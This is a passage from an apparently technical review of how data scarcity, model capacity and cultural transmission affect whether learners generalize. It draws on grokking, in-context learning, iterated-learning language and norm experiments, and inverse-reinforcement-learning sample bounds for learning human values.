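Networks can also lose the rule when their training data stays the same. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained networks for up to ten million steps without weight decay and saw test accuracy collapse long after the networks had generalized. In their digit-recognition task, adding weight decay made the drop much smaller, which fits the view that weight decay helps maintain a general solution. In Verma's (2026) *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, four of 20 networks lost the rule during long training on unchanged data, even though weight decay was on and half of all pairs were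 available. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory.

*Grokking Explained* (2025) rejects any role for dataset size, citing networks that learned from very few examples of a pattern organized into classes and subclasses. That may be a fair objection to a universal threshold, but there is strong evidence that the amount of data matters for modular addition.

### What this means for learning from few examples

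With network size fixed, cutting the data below the critical size favoured memorizing individual cases. A shortage of demonstrations is therefore unlikely, by itself, to push a large model toward a general principle, as the comparison of data with capacity also suggested. Because the networks returned to memorizing, further training on a small dataset might also erode a principle the model already has. But these networks trained for a very large number of steps with weight decay, whereas fine-tuning often makes only a few passes through the data.

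Training a network on another model's outputs can reduce the amount of data it needs to generalize. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, found that networks trained from scratch on 25% of the pairs or less did not generalize. They then trained new networks to match the probabilities that a successful network, the teacher, assigned to every possible answer. These networks generalized from 20% of the pairs, even without weight decay and with a different modulus from the teacher's. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than the correct answer alone, so the new networks had plenty of guidance despite having few examples. Pretraining might give a language model a similar advantage.

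Modular addition is also an unusually simple task. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation assumes there are no circuits between the memorizing ones and the general ones, but norms allow many intermediate rules. A model might learn that lying is wrong, that lying is wrong except to protect someone, or only that certain phrases sound dishonest. With less data, it might fall back on a cruder rule, as the digit classifier did, instead of memorizing cases. The long delay before generalization may also be specific to tasks like modular addition. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that outside algorithmic data, researchers have mostly produced grokking artificially, by making the initial weights much larger than usual.

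Norms also have exceptions, whereas every pair in modular addition obeys the same rule. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) approximated exceptions by replacing up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. The networks memorized the wrong answers, which corrupted their output on new pairs. Yet when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, so the networks had learned the rule alongside the exceptions. Liu and Lu could extract the rule because they knew what form it would take. A method that did not use this knowledge recovered much less, and nobody has a comparable formula for honesty or fairness.

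The exceptions in that experiment were random, so the network could only memorize them. But exceptions to norms usually have reasons. Someone who understands why it is acceptable to lie to a murderer about where a friend is hiding can apply the same reason to new cases, which a model that has only memorized the exception cannot do.

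## Transformers of different widths trained on many tasks

The networks that returned to memorizing sums had one task to learn and a fixed size. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues varied both the number of tasks and the network's width, meaning the number of units in a layer, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). Narrower transformers relied more on a general method and less on stored tasks, as the argument from scarcity predicts when capacity is limited. Examples were plentiful because a program generated new ones at every training step.

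### Urns, regressions and labels

In-context learning is a model's ability to adapt its predictions to its input without changing its weights. Wurgaft and colleagues studied it in three settings.

In the simplest setting, each task is an urn holding balls of several types in unknown proportions. The model receives a series of draws and predicts the next ball. In linear regression, each task is a hidden list of coefficients. The model receives pairs of inputs and noisy outputs and predicts the output for a new input. In classification, each task is an item–label pair. The model receives labeled items, followed by a noisy copy of one of them, and predicts that item's label.

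Before training, Wurgaft and colleagues randomly drew a fixed set of 4 to 4,096 tasks, and every training sequence came from that set. They then tested the models on familiar tasks and on newly drawn ones.

### Remembering the urns or counting the balls

They compared each trained model with two ideal predictors. For the urns, the memorizing predictor stores the proportions in every training urn. It calculates how likely each urn is, given the balls drawn so far, and averages the stored proportions using those probabilities as weights. The generalizing predictor stores no urns. It assumes only that all proportions were equally likely at the outset, in which case the best estimate is the add-one rule. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, give it as

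(draws of this type + 1) / (all draws so far + number of types).

Suppose there are three colours and two training urns. Urn A is 80% red, 10% blue and 10% green, and urn B is 10% red, 80% blue and 10% green. Four draws from urn A give three reds and a blue. Urn A produces that sequence with probability 0.8³ × 0.1 = 0.0512, and urn B with probability 0.1³ × 0.8 = 0.0008. The memorizing predictor therefore assigns 98% probability to urn A and predicts red with probability 79%, close to the true 80%. The add-one rule gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 3), or 57%.

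Now suppose the draws come from a new urn and give three greens and a red. Neither stored urn has much green. Because of the one red ball, the memorizing predictor puts 89% probability on urn A and predicts green with probability only 10%. The add-one rule again gives 57%, this time for green.

The predictors differ in the same way in the other settings. For regression, the memorizing predictor averages stored lists of coefficients, while the generalizing predictor estimates new ones by ridge regression, a standard fitting method that favours small coefficients. For classification, the memorizing predictor retrieves the label of a stored item, and the generalizing predictor copies the label of the most similar item in the input.

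Cagnetta and Christensen find the word "memorizing" misleading here, because the predictor stores the urns and not the individual sequences. It predicts new sequences from a familiar urn well, but it treats a sequence from an unfamiliar urn as if it came from one of the urns it stored.

To place a trained model between the two predictors, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated a relative distance:

½ × (1 + (distance to generalizing − distance to memorizing) / distance between the predictors).

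The result is 0 for a model that matches the generalizing predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor. If a model gave green a probability of 45% in the second example, it would be 12 percentage points from the add-one rule and 35 from the memorizing predictor. The two predictors are 47 points apart, so the model's relative distance would be about 0.26. The real measure compares whole predictions instead of a single probability. It makes sense only for a model that lies roughly between the two predictors. Models don't do so very early in training, so Wurgaft and colleagues left that phase out of their theory.

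### More tasks and longer training

With few tasks, the trained models behaved like the memorizing predictor, and with many tasks like the generalizing one. At middling numbers of tasks, they first came close to the generalizing predictor and later moved toward the memorizing one. Wurgaft and colleagues explain both patterns with a formula for the odds between the predictors:

log odds of memorizing = γ × *N*^(1 − α) × Δ*L* − log 2 × ((*K*mem)^β − (*K*gen)^β).

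*N* is the number of training steps. Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. *K*mem and *K*gen are the sizes, in bits, of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing a short program for each, along with any tables it needs. γ scales the evidence, α makes the evidence build up more slowly than it would for an ideal learner, and β determines how heavily complexity counts. The trade-off between loss and complexity has the same form as in two-part description length.

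Adding tasks lengthens the memorizing predictor's table, which raises *K*mem. It also shrinks Δ*L*, because a large collection of urns resembles the full range of possible urns. Both changes favour the generalizing predictor. Longer training increases only the first term, so it favours memorizing as long as memorizing gives a lower loss.

With the invented values α = 0.5, β = 0.5, γΔ*L* = 0.2, *K*mem = 10,000 and *K*gen = 1,000, the complexity term is about 47, and memorizing overtakes generalizing after (47.4 / 0.2)², or about 56,000 steps. If doubling the number of tasks raises *K*mem to 20,000, the switch comes after about 145,000 steps, even if Δ*L* stays the same. The time to the switch therefore grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this faster growth in the urn setting, where they trained on 512 tasks for ten million steps. The last two switches they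 observed came later than the formula predicted.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three adjustable constants separately for each of 72 combinations of setting, network width, input length and task size. The predicted odds then correlated with the measured relative distances at 0.98 to 0.99. The estimate of complexity is the weak point. In three of the classification conditions it failed to explain why networks memorized small collections, and they corrected this by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's program by five.

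Cagnetta and Christensen reach similar conclusions about the urns without fitting any constants. *D* urns with *K* types of ball have about *D* × *K* unknown proportions, and no learner can estimate them well until it has seen more draws than that. With 512 urns and 32 types, this means over 16,000 draws, or 128 sequences of 128 balls. The amount of data needed to learn the add-one rule doesn't depend on the number of urns, so with enough urns a network learns the rule first. They conclude that as the data grow, the network will inevitably return to memorizing unless something limits its parameters or training.

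In this setting a shortage of data protects the general rule, whereas in modular addition it destroyed the rule. In modular addition, a short list of sums was simpler to represent than the rule for adding. Here, the add-one rule is simpler to represent than a table of urns, unless the table has only a few urns.

### What width changes

Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the transformer's feedforward layers, which process each position in the input separately. They mainly used widths of 32, 256 and 512 units, and kept the network's main internal representation at 64 dimensions. Networks with wider layers needed more tasks before they resembled the generalizing predictor. The fitted value of β also fell roughly exponentially as width grew. Because β is an exponent, a small drop has a large effect. In the invented example, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the complexity term from 47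 to 17, and memorizing takes over after about 7,000 steps instead of 56,000. The fall in β is not separate evidence, however, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted β to the behaviour of the same networks.

A separate experiment confirms the direction of the effect. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, gave three major tasks 90% of the training data and divided the rest among a varying number of minor tasks. They changed the width of the main representation and recorded roughly how many minor tasks it took for the network to switch to generalizing.

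| Width | Minor tasks at the switch |
| --- | --- |
| 32 | 30 |
| 64 | 80 |
| 128 | 150 |
| 256 | 320 |
| 512 | 390 |

The switch happened at different numbers of minor tasks, but it happened at every width, and with 1,024 minor tasks all the networks generalized. The amount of data per task also mattered. A network of width 128 generalized when 256 minor tasks shared a tenth of the data. When Yan and colleagues instead kept each minor task's share constant, so that the total share grew with the number of tasks, the same network still favoured the memorized tasks at 256 minor tasks.

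Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, found a similar pattern in an exactly solvable one-layer model. Longer training made predictions on new tasks worse when the model was trained on 10 regression tasks, but better when it was trained on 100. Models with more parameters needed more tasks to do equally well. However, Bai and Huang enlarged the model by giving the inputs more dimensions, which also makes the regression harder, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of capacity.

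It is less clear that width works by providing room. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained networks on random processes in which each state depends on the one before, and found two thresholds in the number of processes. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 processes memorized them without finding the best general method. Networks trained on between 94 and roughly 7,000 found that method but would lose it with enough further training. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect networks to keep the method indefinitely, though they extrapolated this figure from shorter runs.

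The lower threshold depends on learning speed. It roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general method without changing the network's size. They attribute the upper threshold to capacity. In a simplified model, the corresponding threshold grew almost exponentially with the size of the representation that identifies the task, and it fell tenfold when they removed one of the layers that read this representation. Wurgaft and colleagues stopped most of their runs at 100,000 steps, so their wider networks may have memorized more because they had more capacity, because they learned the tasks faster, or both.

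These experiments provide the clearest support in this reference for the capacity version of the claim. Researchers varied network size directly, and smaller networks generalized from fewer tasks in more than one setting. But reducing capacity only lowers the number of training tasks needed to generalize, and a narrow network trained on a handful of tasks still memorizes them. The general methods were also very simple, and the new test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. As the first urn example showed, a general method also predicts familiar tasks less accurately than memorization does, so a smaller model might handle unfamiliar norms better but do worse on the norms it was trained on.

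### Regular signals and regular hidden layers

The result on width fits the finding in the thesis *Information Structure in Mappings* that less capacity makes agents' signals more regular, but it is harder to reconcile with the finding that larger hidden representations are more regular. Regularity here means how predictably a system expresses the same property. Someone who always says "dog" is more regular than someone who says "puppy", "hound" or "mutt" depending on the occasion. The thesis also reports that, among models with one million to 12 billion parameters, larger ones could accommodate more variation with context.

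Both findings about regularity can hold because signals and hidden layers serve different purposes. An agent with little capacity can't keep many alternative words for the same meaning, so it settles on one. A hidden layer has to represent both the meaning and the context. These may interfere with each other when the layer has few dimensions, while a layer with many can represent "dog" the same way everywhere and represent the context along other directions. This explanation is a conjecture, but the simplified model of Gibson and colleagues gives it some support. That model could match the best general method only when its task representation had about as many dimensions as there were probabilities to estimate. With too few dimensions it couldn't generalize fully, and extra dimensions made memorization easier.

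Orderly structure in a hidden layer also doesn't prove that a network has learned a general method. Yan and colleagues found very orderly structure in networks that had memorized three tasks. Each task had its own direction in the network's internal activity, and the network combined these directions in proportion to each task's probability given the input. For unfamiliar tasks, networks that generalized used other directions, nearly at right angles to these. Similarly, finding a separate direction for each of several moral traditions in a language model would not show how the model handles a tradition absent from its training data.

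### What "many tasks" would mean for norms

An urn could correspond to a situation, a culture or a person, and the generalizing predictor would be something different in each case.

If each task is a kind of situation, such as sharing food or keeping a secret, then generalizing means working out how to handle an unfamiliar kind from a few judgments. This is closest to the conclusion of the argument from scarcity. If each task is a culture or a person, a model that generalizes can infer a stranger's norms from a few of that stranger's judgments. That would be useful for value learning, but the model need not hold any of those norms itself. The add-one rule treats all colours alike and adapts to a cruel community as readily as to a kind one, so this kind of generalization isn't enough for a developer who wants a model to be honest with everyone.

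The choice also affects the number of tasks. There are about 200 countries, and Yan's network of width 512 still favoured memorized tasks when there were 256 of them. Thresholds differ between kinds of task, so this figure does not carry over directly, but labelling data by country seems unlikely to stop a large language model from memorizing each country's norms. There are far more people than countries, and Yan's result on data per task suggests that a few judgments from each of very many people would encourage inference better than thousands of judgments from each of a few people.

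Even a million people may provide little diversity if they mostly agree. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks occupy, and shows that such diversity can let a model generalize to regions with zero probability under the training distribution. By that standard, fifty people who disagree about many separate questions could be more diverse than a million who differ only in how strict they are. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that, in a simplified regression model, the threshold persists even when the training tasks have their own structure, whatever tasks the model is tested on.

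## Artificial languages passed on through a few examples

The networks in the experiments on digits, sums and urns learned from data that did not depend on their own mistakes, but people learn a language from others who learned it the same way, so one person's mistakes can become part of what the next person hears. Researchers call this iterated learning. Nobody hears the whole of a language, and the limit on how much each learner sees of the previous learner's output is called the transmission bottleneck. In laboratory chains of learners with such a bottleneck, random words turned into orderly systems within ten generations. Every learner in these chains had few examples, but the language could change as it was passed on.

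### An alien language

In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) taught university students an "alien" language with words for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle moving horizontally, bouncing or spiralling. At the start, every picture had its own random word of two to four syllables. Each participant studied 14 of the pictures with their words, then typed a word for each of the 27. Those answers became the language for the next participant, who studied a new random set of 14. Kirby and colleagues ran four chains of ten participants this way, and four more with one change to the procedure.

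The first person in a chain could not work out the 13 missing words, because the words in a random language follow no pattern. But the average difference between one participant's words and the previous participant's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, fell by about 0.75 over the ten generations. Near the end of some chains, participants reproduced the whole language perfectly, including words they had never seen.

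They could do so because the languages had lost most of their words. The four chains ended with two, four, four and five words. In one of them, *tuge* came to mean anything moving horizontally and *poi* anything spiralling, while bouncing objects had a different word for each shape. Colour no longer affected the choice of word. Ambiguity helped only when it followed a pattern. If one word means both a black spiralling triangle and a red bouncing square, a learner who has seen only the triangle cannot guess the word for the square. If a word covers everything that spirals, the learner can pick it up from any spiralling picture.

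According to *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, earlier simulations had led the experimenters to expect a compositional language instead, one whose words are built from meaningful parts. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* cites an argument by Cornish that all those simulations had in some way prevented learners from using one word for everything. A one-word language is even more compressible than a compositional one, so a preference for simplicity alone favours it.

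### Removing the duplicates

For the other four chains, Kirby and colleagues filtered the training set. If a word named several of the pictures chosen for study, the participant saw it with only one of them. People could still use one word for several pictures, but the next person would not see this in training. These chains kept between 12 and 23 words and still became easier to learn, with error falling by about 0.43.

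| Generation | Average number of words, unfiltered | Average number of words, filtered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 27 | 27 |
| 1 | 20.3 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 17.8 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 15.8 |

The starting languages had no duplicates to remove, so the first participants did the same task in both experiments, and they lost about the same number of words. The filter made a difference only over several generations.

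In one filtered chain, the words came to consist of three parts, for colour, shape and movement, with one exception. Such a language needs nine parts instead of 27 separate words. Before filtering, someone who studies 14 pictures sees each part between four and five times on average, and has about a one in 6,500 chance of missing any given part. If the words were unrelated, the same person would never see 13 of the 27 words.

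The participants already spoke languages with meaningful parts, so they may have imposed a familiar pattern. Kirby and colleagues reply that the unfiltered chains should then have become compositional too, which they did not. This shows that the filter mattered, though a familiar pattern may still have helped once the filter had blocked the easier solution. *Language evolution in the lab* reports a similar experiment with children, whose languages became more learnable without a significant increase in structure. Four chains per condition is a small sample, but Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, cites a larger replication by Beckner and colleagues in which compositional structure again evolved.

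### Learnable and useful

The filter stood in for real speakers' need to be understood. Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, replaced it with actual communication. Two participants learned the same language and then took turns sending each other words. The receiver had to pick the right picture from several, so a word that fitted all of them was useless. The next pair then learned one participant's final words. The pictures combined three shapes with four textures, and the languages developed words with one part for the shape and another for the texture.

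In a comparison condition, the same two people played throughout, so nobody new had to learn the language. Their words stayed distinct but mostly unrelated to one another, since two people who already know a list of words well have little reason to reorganize it.

Kirby and colleagues found the same three outcomes in a simulation whose learners had no native language. The learners favoured languages whose grammars had a short description. They ended up with one word for everything when the simulation had new learners but no communication. When they communicated but no new learners joined, they kept a separate word for every meaning. Compositional languages emerged only when the simulation included both communication and new learners.

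However, having few examples can encourage structure even without new learners, provided that communicating partners still need to tell things apart. Smith reports that in the same model, a fixed pair can develop a compositional language if the partners have seen very little of the original language before they start communicating. Similarly, in a later experiment with people, pairs with minimal training made their language simpler while using it.

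The same problem arises for values. The most compact set of values gives the same verdict on everything, as a model does when it refuses every request. In ordinary training, such a rule is penalized because it gets many cases wrong. In a chain, each learner trains on the previous learner's answers, so once a distinction has disappeared from those answers, a learner is no longer penalized for ignoring it. Preserving the distinction therefore requires some outside pressure.

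### How a slight preference can take over

A chain can also magnify a preference too weak to notice in any one learner. Models of this effect usually assume Bayesian learners, who judge each possible language *h* after seeing data *d* by

*P*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *P*(*d* | *h*) × *P*(*h*),

where *P*(*h*) is the learner's preference before seeing any data.

Suppose learners think regular past tenses are more probable than irregular ones, by 51% to 49%, and always choose the more probable form for a verb they have not heard. Each learner hears half of all verbs, and in each generation 5% of regular verbs become irregular by accident (all these numbers are invented). The share of irregular verbs then settles at 0.05 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 9%. If learners hear 90% of the verbs instead, it settles at 0.05 / (0.1 + 0.05), or about 33%. Raising the initial preference from 51% to 80% changes neither figure,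 because learners still choose the regular form for every unheard verb. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes a fuller model with the same two features, in which less data per learner made the languages more regular and the strength of the preference made no difference.

The result depends on how learners choose a language. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof by Griffiths and Kalish that the chain converges to the learners' prior preferences if they pick each language at random in proportion to its probability. A 51% preference would then stay at 51%, and the amount of data would affect only how quickly the chain converged.

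### Neural networks in the same position

Neural networks show both the amplification and the collapse. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik passed quantifiers, words such as "most" or "at least three", through 300 generations of ten small networks. "At least three" is monotone because it stays true when the number rises, unlike "exactly three". A single network learns monotone quantifiers slightly more easily. The chains started from random quantifiers and magnified this small bias until monotone ones emerged.

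The most recent results on collapse come from *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), which studies communication between two networks rather than a chain of generations. A speaker network saw a few worked examples of how to transform a coloured grid and sent eight symbols to another network, which had to transform a new grid without seeing the examples. When the speaker learned only from the other network's success and had to handle both simple and complicated transformations from the start, it ended up sending almost the same message every time. The pair solved 2.3% of new three-step transformations. They solved 15.0% when an extra training term rewarded the speaker for making its messages depend on what it saw. Starting with simple transformations worked about as well, at 15.8%.

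Capone also re-analysed the 2008 word counts and found the same contrast between chains with and without pressure for distinct words. But with a different collection of transformations, the networks never collapsed, and none of four proposed explanations predicted which collections carried a risk of collapse.

*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) points out that most deep-learning versions of iterated learning limit the information a student can extract from its examples, not the number of examples. Results from networks therefore do not always concern a shortage of examples. Limiting the number of examples also does not guarantee success. In a simulation by De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026), described in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, languages failed to pass between generations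 when some parts of meanings were much more common than others, even though learners reliably acquired the common parts. Examples of moral behaviour are probably uneven in the same way.

### Data that change to suit the learner

A single model trained on little data is like the first participant in a chain, who had to learn the language as it was. Later participants saw no more examples than the first, and their capacity was no different. The thesis on communicating agents found that capacity can also affect regularity. Later participants succeeded because earlier ones, learning from too few examples, had made mistakes that turned the language into one that could be learned from a few examples.

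This difference is serious for value learning. Participants came to agree closely with their predecessors while most of the original 27 words disappeared. A developer wants a model to match people's values as they are, and people will not simplify their values to suit the model. Several generations of models, each trained on the previous one's judgments, would be closer to the laboratory chains. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) notes the prediction that such a chain drifts toward what its learners already expect and away from the evidence. The resulting values might be compact, consistent and easy to learn, but they might not be the ones people held at the start.

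### Passing on norms

In several experiments, people have passed norms to one another, but none showed learners part of a community's moral judgments and then looked for reusable principles in how they judged the remaining cases. The inference from words built of parts to structured values therefore rests on analogy. The experiments do show that norms can become simpler as people pass them on, though this sometimes has drawbacks.

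Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, told participants about imaginary creatures called Glerks, for whom some action was dangerous, such as eating poisonous purple berries. Participants wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child, and the next participant read only that message. Over four generations, more and more messages gave an order, such as "Don't eat the purple berries", without the reason. Average agreement that the action was forbidden rose from 3.48 to 4.32 on a six-point scale, although nobody had originally said it was forbidden. The study included 1,859 people and five scenarios, but all were English-speaking adults in the United States.

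The bare order is less helpful in new cases, such as whether the juice is dangerous too. In another experiment, the berries were unsafe only for a different group, the Hibbles, yet later participants increasingly thought Glerks must not eat them. The messages had lost the distinction between the groups, much as the alien languages had lost colour. When Partington and colleagues started a chain with a bare prohibition instead, some participants supplied a reason of their own, and ratings of the berries' danger rose. Learners can fill in a missing reason this way, but it may differ from the original.

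In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) studied a single step of transmission with 674 pairs of people. The pairs had to choose parking spaces without colliding, and could save money by choosing different spaces of the same colour. Each person had first learned one of three fairly complicated strategies from an earlier pair. When partners had learned different strategies and could not talk, only 11% of pairs kept either one. The few pairs that did well often settled on a simpler rule that always gave the same person the better space, dropping the turn-taking that had made one of the original strategies fair. When partners could talk halfway through, 52% kept an inherited strategy, close to the 59% among pairs who had learned the same one. Communication preserved complexity, as it preserved distinct words in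 the language experiments. Yu and Thompson note that the fairer strategies in their task were also more complex, so pressure toward simplicity worked against fairness.

Other norms survive transmission if learners see enough of them. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), simulated agents that lived only 50 steps could pass on prohibitions, but agents had to live longer to pass on obligations attached to particular roles, because each could observe only two others in its role. The cost of enforcing a norm also matters. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) had groups of ten students leave written advice for the next group about a game in which people could profit by letting others contribute. Punishing these free riders became common when it was free. When each punishment cost one cent, it died out by the fourth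 generation in one series, then recovered until about half the group was punishing.

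## How many demonstrations a low-dimensional set of preferences needs

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that evolution may already have simplified people's values, although they will not adapt to the learner as the alien languages did. In this account, human motivation passes through a few narrow channels in the brain, which lets a tiny genetic change alter behaviour locally. Someone learning a person's values from behaviour would then have only a few numbers to estimate. According to the post, lossy compression of this kind could explain why people's values are often inconsistent and also make those values learnable.

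The scarce data here are demonstrations of behaviour. The compact structure is supposed to exist in people already, so scarcity doesn't have to create it. The post's author spent a few hours on the question and is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores every situation, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an expert's behaviour and infers a reward function that could explain it. The post takes its numbers from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), which uses driving as an example. A good driver would struggle to write down how much a safe following distance matters compared with staying in the right lane, but can easily show someone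 how to drive.

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a sum of *k* known features with unknown weights. Each feature is between 0 and 1, such as whether the car has just hit another one. The learner uses *m* trajectories, or runs of the expert's behaviour, to estimate how much of each feature the expert encounters on average. Later steps count for less because their contribution is multiplied by a discount factor γ once for each step that has passed. With γ = 0.99, the estimate effectively covers about 100 steps.

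The expert's total reward is the sum of these *k* averages, each multiplied by its weight. A learner whose own averages are close to the expert's must therefore earn nearly the same reward, whatever the weights are. This means that the learner can match the expert without finding out what the expert valued, and Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may not recover the true reward function. They prove that the learner comes within ε of the expert's total reward, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

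*m* ≥ 2*k* / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2*k* / δ).

### Ten dimensions or a thousand

The post sets ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 2,000,000 × *k*. For *k* = 10, the logarithm is about 6, which gives 120 million trajectories. For *k* = 1,000, it is about 10.6, which gives 21 billion, or 177 times as many. The post concludes that "we are doomed" if complex values need at least 20 billion samples, but that learning might become feasible if values have few dimensions.

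The theorem doesn't support the first half of that conclusion. It gives a sufficient number of trajectories, but fewer might also be enough. In one of Abbeel and Ng's own experiments, an agent moved around a grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99. With the post's settings, the theorem's bound would be about a billion trajectories, yet the agent came close to the expert's performance after a few. In a driving simulator, the algorithm imitated five styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible, after a single two-minute demonstration of each. The grid experiment does support the direction of the post's argument, because the agent needed fewer trajectories when it knew in advance which features carried any reward.

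The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, when it is actually 0.1%, because ε is an amount of total reward, which can reach 1 / (1 − γ) = 100. A 10% tolerance means ε = 10, which reduces the number of trajectories by a factor of 10,000.

Changing ε leaves the ratio of 177 as it was, but a better proof nearly eliminates it. Abbeel and Ng bound the combined error of all *k* averages, so each average has to be more precise when there are more of them. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, bound only the largest single error, which is enough when the weights add up to one. Their condition is

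*m* ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2*k* / δ),

where ε′ is at most a third of ε. The number of features now appears only inside the logarithm. Syed and Schapire believe that the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

| Sufficient number of trajectories | *k* = 10 | *k* = 1,000 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million | 177 |
| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
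| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 10, γ = 0.99 | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
| Syed and Schapire, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 | 108 million | 191 million | 1.8 |

In this framework, learning preferences with a thousand dimensions is not much harder than learning preferences with ten. But it assumes that the learner already knows the features, and finding them may well be the hardest part of learning human values.

### Evidence that preferences have few dimensions

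The post cites two papers in support of low dimensionality. In one of them, *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 550,000 pairs of answers in which a person or a GPT model preferred one answer to the other. A reward model represents each answer internally as a list of numbers, 2,048 in the smaller model they used and 4,096 in the larger. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's list from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can serve as a reward model that favours whichever answer lies further along it.

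Luo and colleagues tested the top 100 directions. The first had the best overall accuracy, and most of the others that did well on some attribute were among the first 40. They used five examples of each new preference to decide how to mix the 100 directions. With the smaller model, average accuracy reached 90%, compared with 71% for an ordinary reward model with a single score. Using more than 100 directions brought no further gain.

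These figures suggest dozens of useful directions, but the post's calculation assumes ten. With *k* = 100, Abbeel and Ng's bound gives 1.7 billion trajectories, 14 times the figure for ten dimensions. The choice of directions may also matter less than it seems, since 100 random ones, mixed in the same way, reached 85%. The analysis ranks directions by how much answers differ, regardless of who chose which answer, so it doesn't measure how many ways people differ.

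The other paper, *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), compared Llama-3.2-1B with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Chaudhury copied the tuned model's internal activity into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how far this shifted the original toward the preferred answers in 80 pairs. In one middle layer, a reconstruction from four components had as large an effect as the full activity (161.6 against 160.3). The post quotes Chaudhury's statement that these components hold about 15% of the variance, but the paper's table gives 98.6%. If the higher figure is right, the four components contain nearly all the variance in that layer, so their large effect is unsurprising. Chaudhury notes that other models and datasets might give different results. The experiment also describes how one model responded to training, which may have little to do with how many dimensions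 people's values have.

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) examines people's reasons more directly. It used GPT-4o to infer why raters had preferred one chatbot answer to another in 18,319 comparisons. GPT-4o produced 4,469 distinct reasons, and 21 categories covered more than 89% of them. The most common categories were clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, so the finding is mostly about what makes an answer good rather than about moral values.

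### Models that assume few dimensions

Low-rank preference models build the assumption in. They learn *K* directions that all users share, plus *K* weights for each user, and score an answer by

(user's weight 1 × position along direction 1) + … + (user's weight *K* × position along direction *K*).

A new user then needs only enough comparisons to set *K* weights. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) gives defaults of 16 directions for one such model, PReF, and eight for another, LoRe. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues introduced PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and inferred each user's weights from 10 responses. In human evaluations, the resulting answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. This shows that assuming few directions can be useful, but the assumption could be useful even if people's preferences had many more.

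The closest thing to a test is *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), which splits each user's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation. The paper applies this model to PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets that record who made each choice. On Community Alignment, its accuracy on new pairs was about 67% with either one direction or 20, compared with 64% for an existing reward model. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users, learning a personal deviation from 5, 10, 25 or 50 pairs never did better than using the common weights, and with five pairs it did worse.

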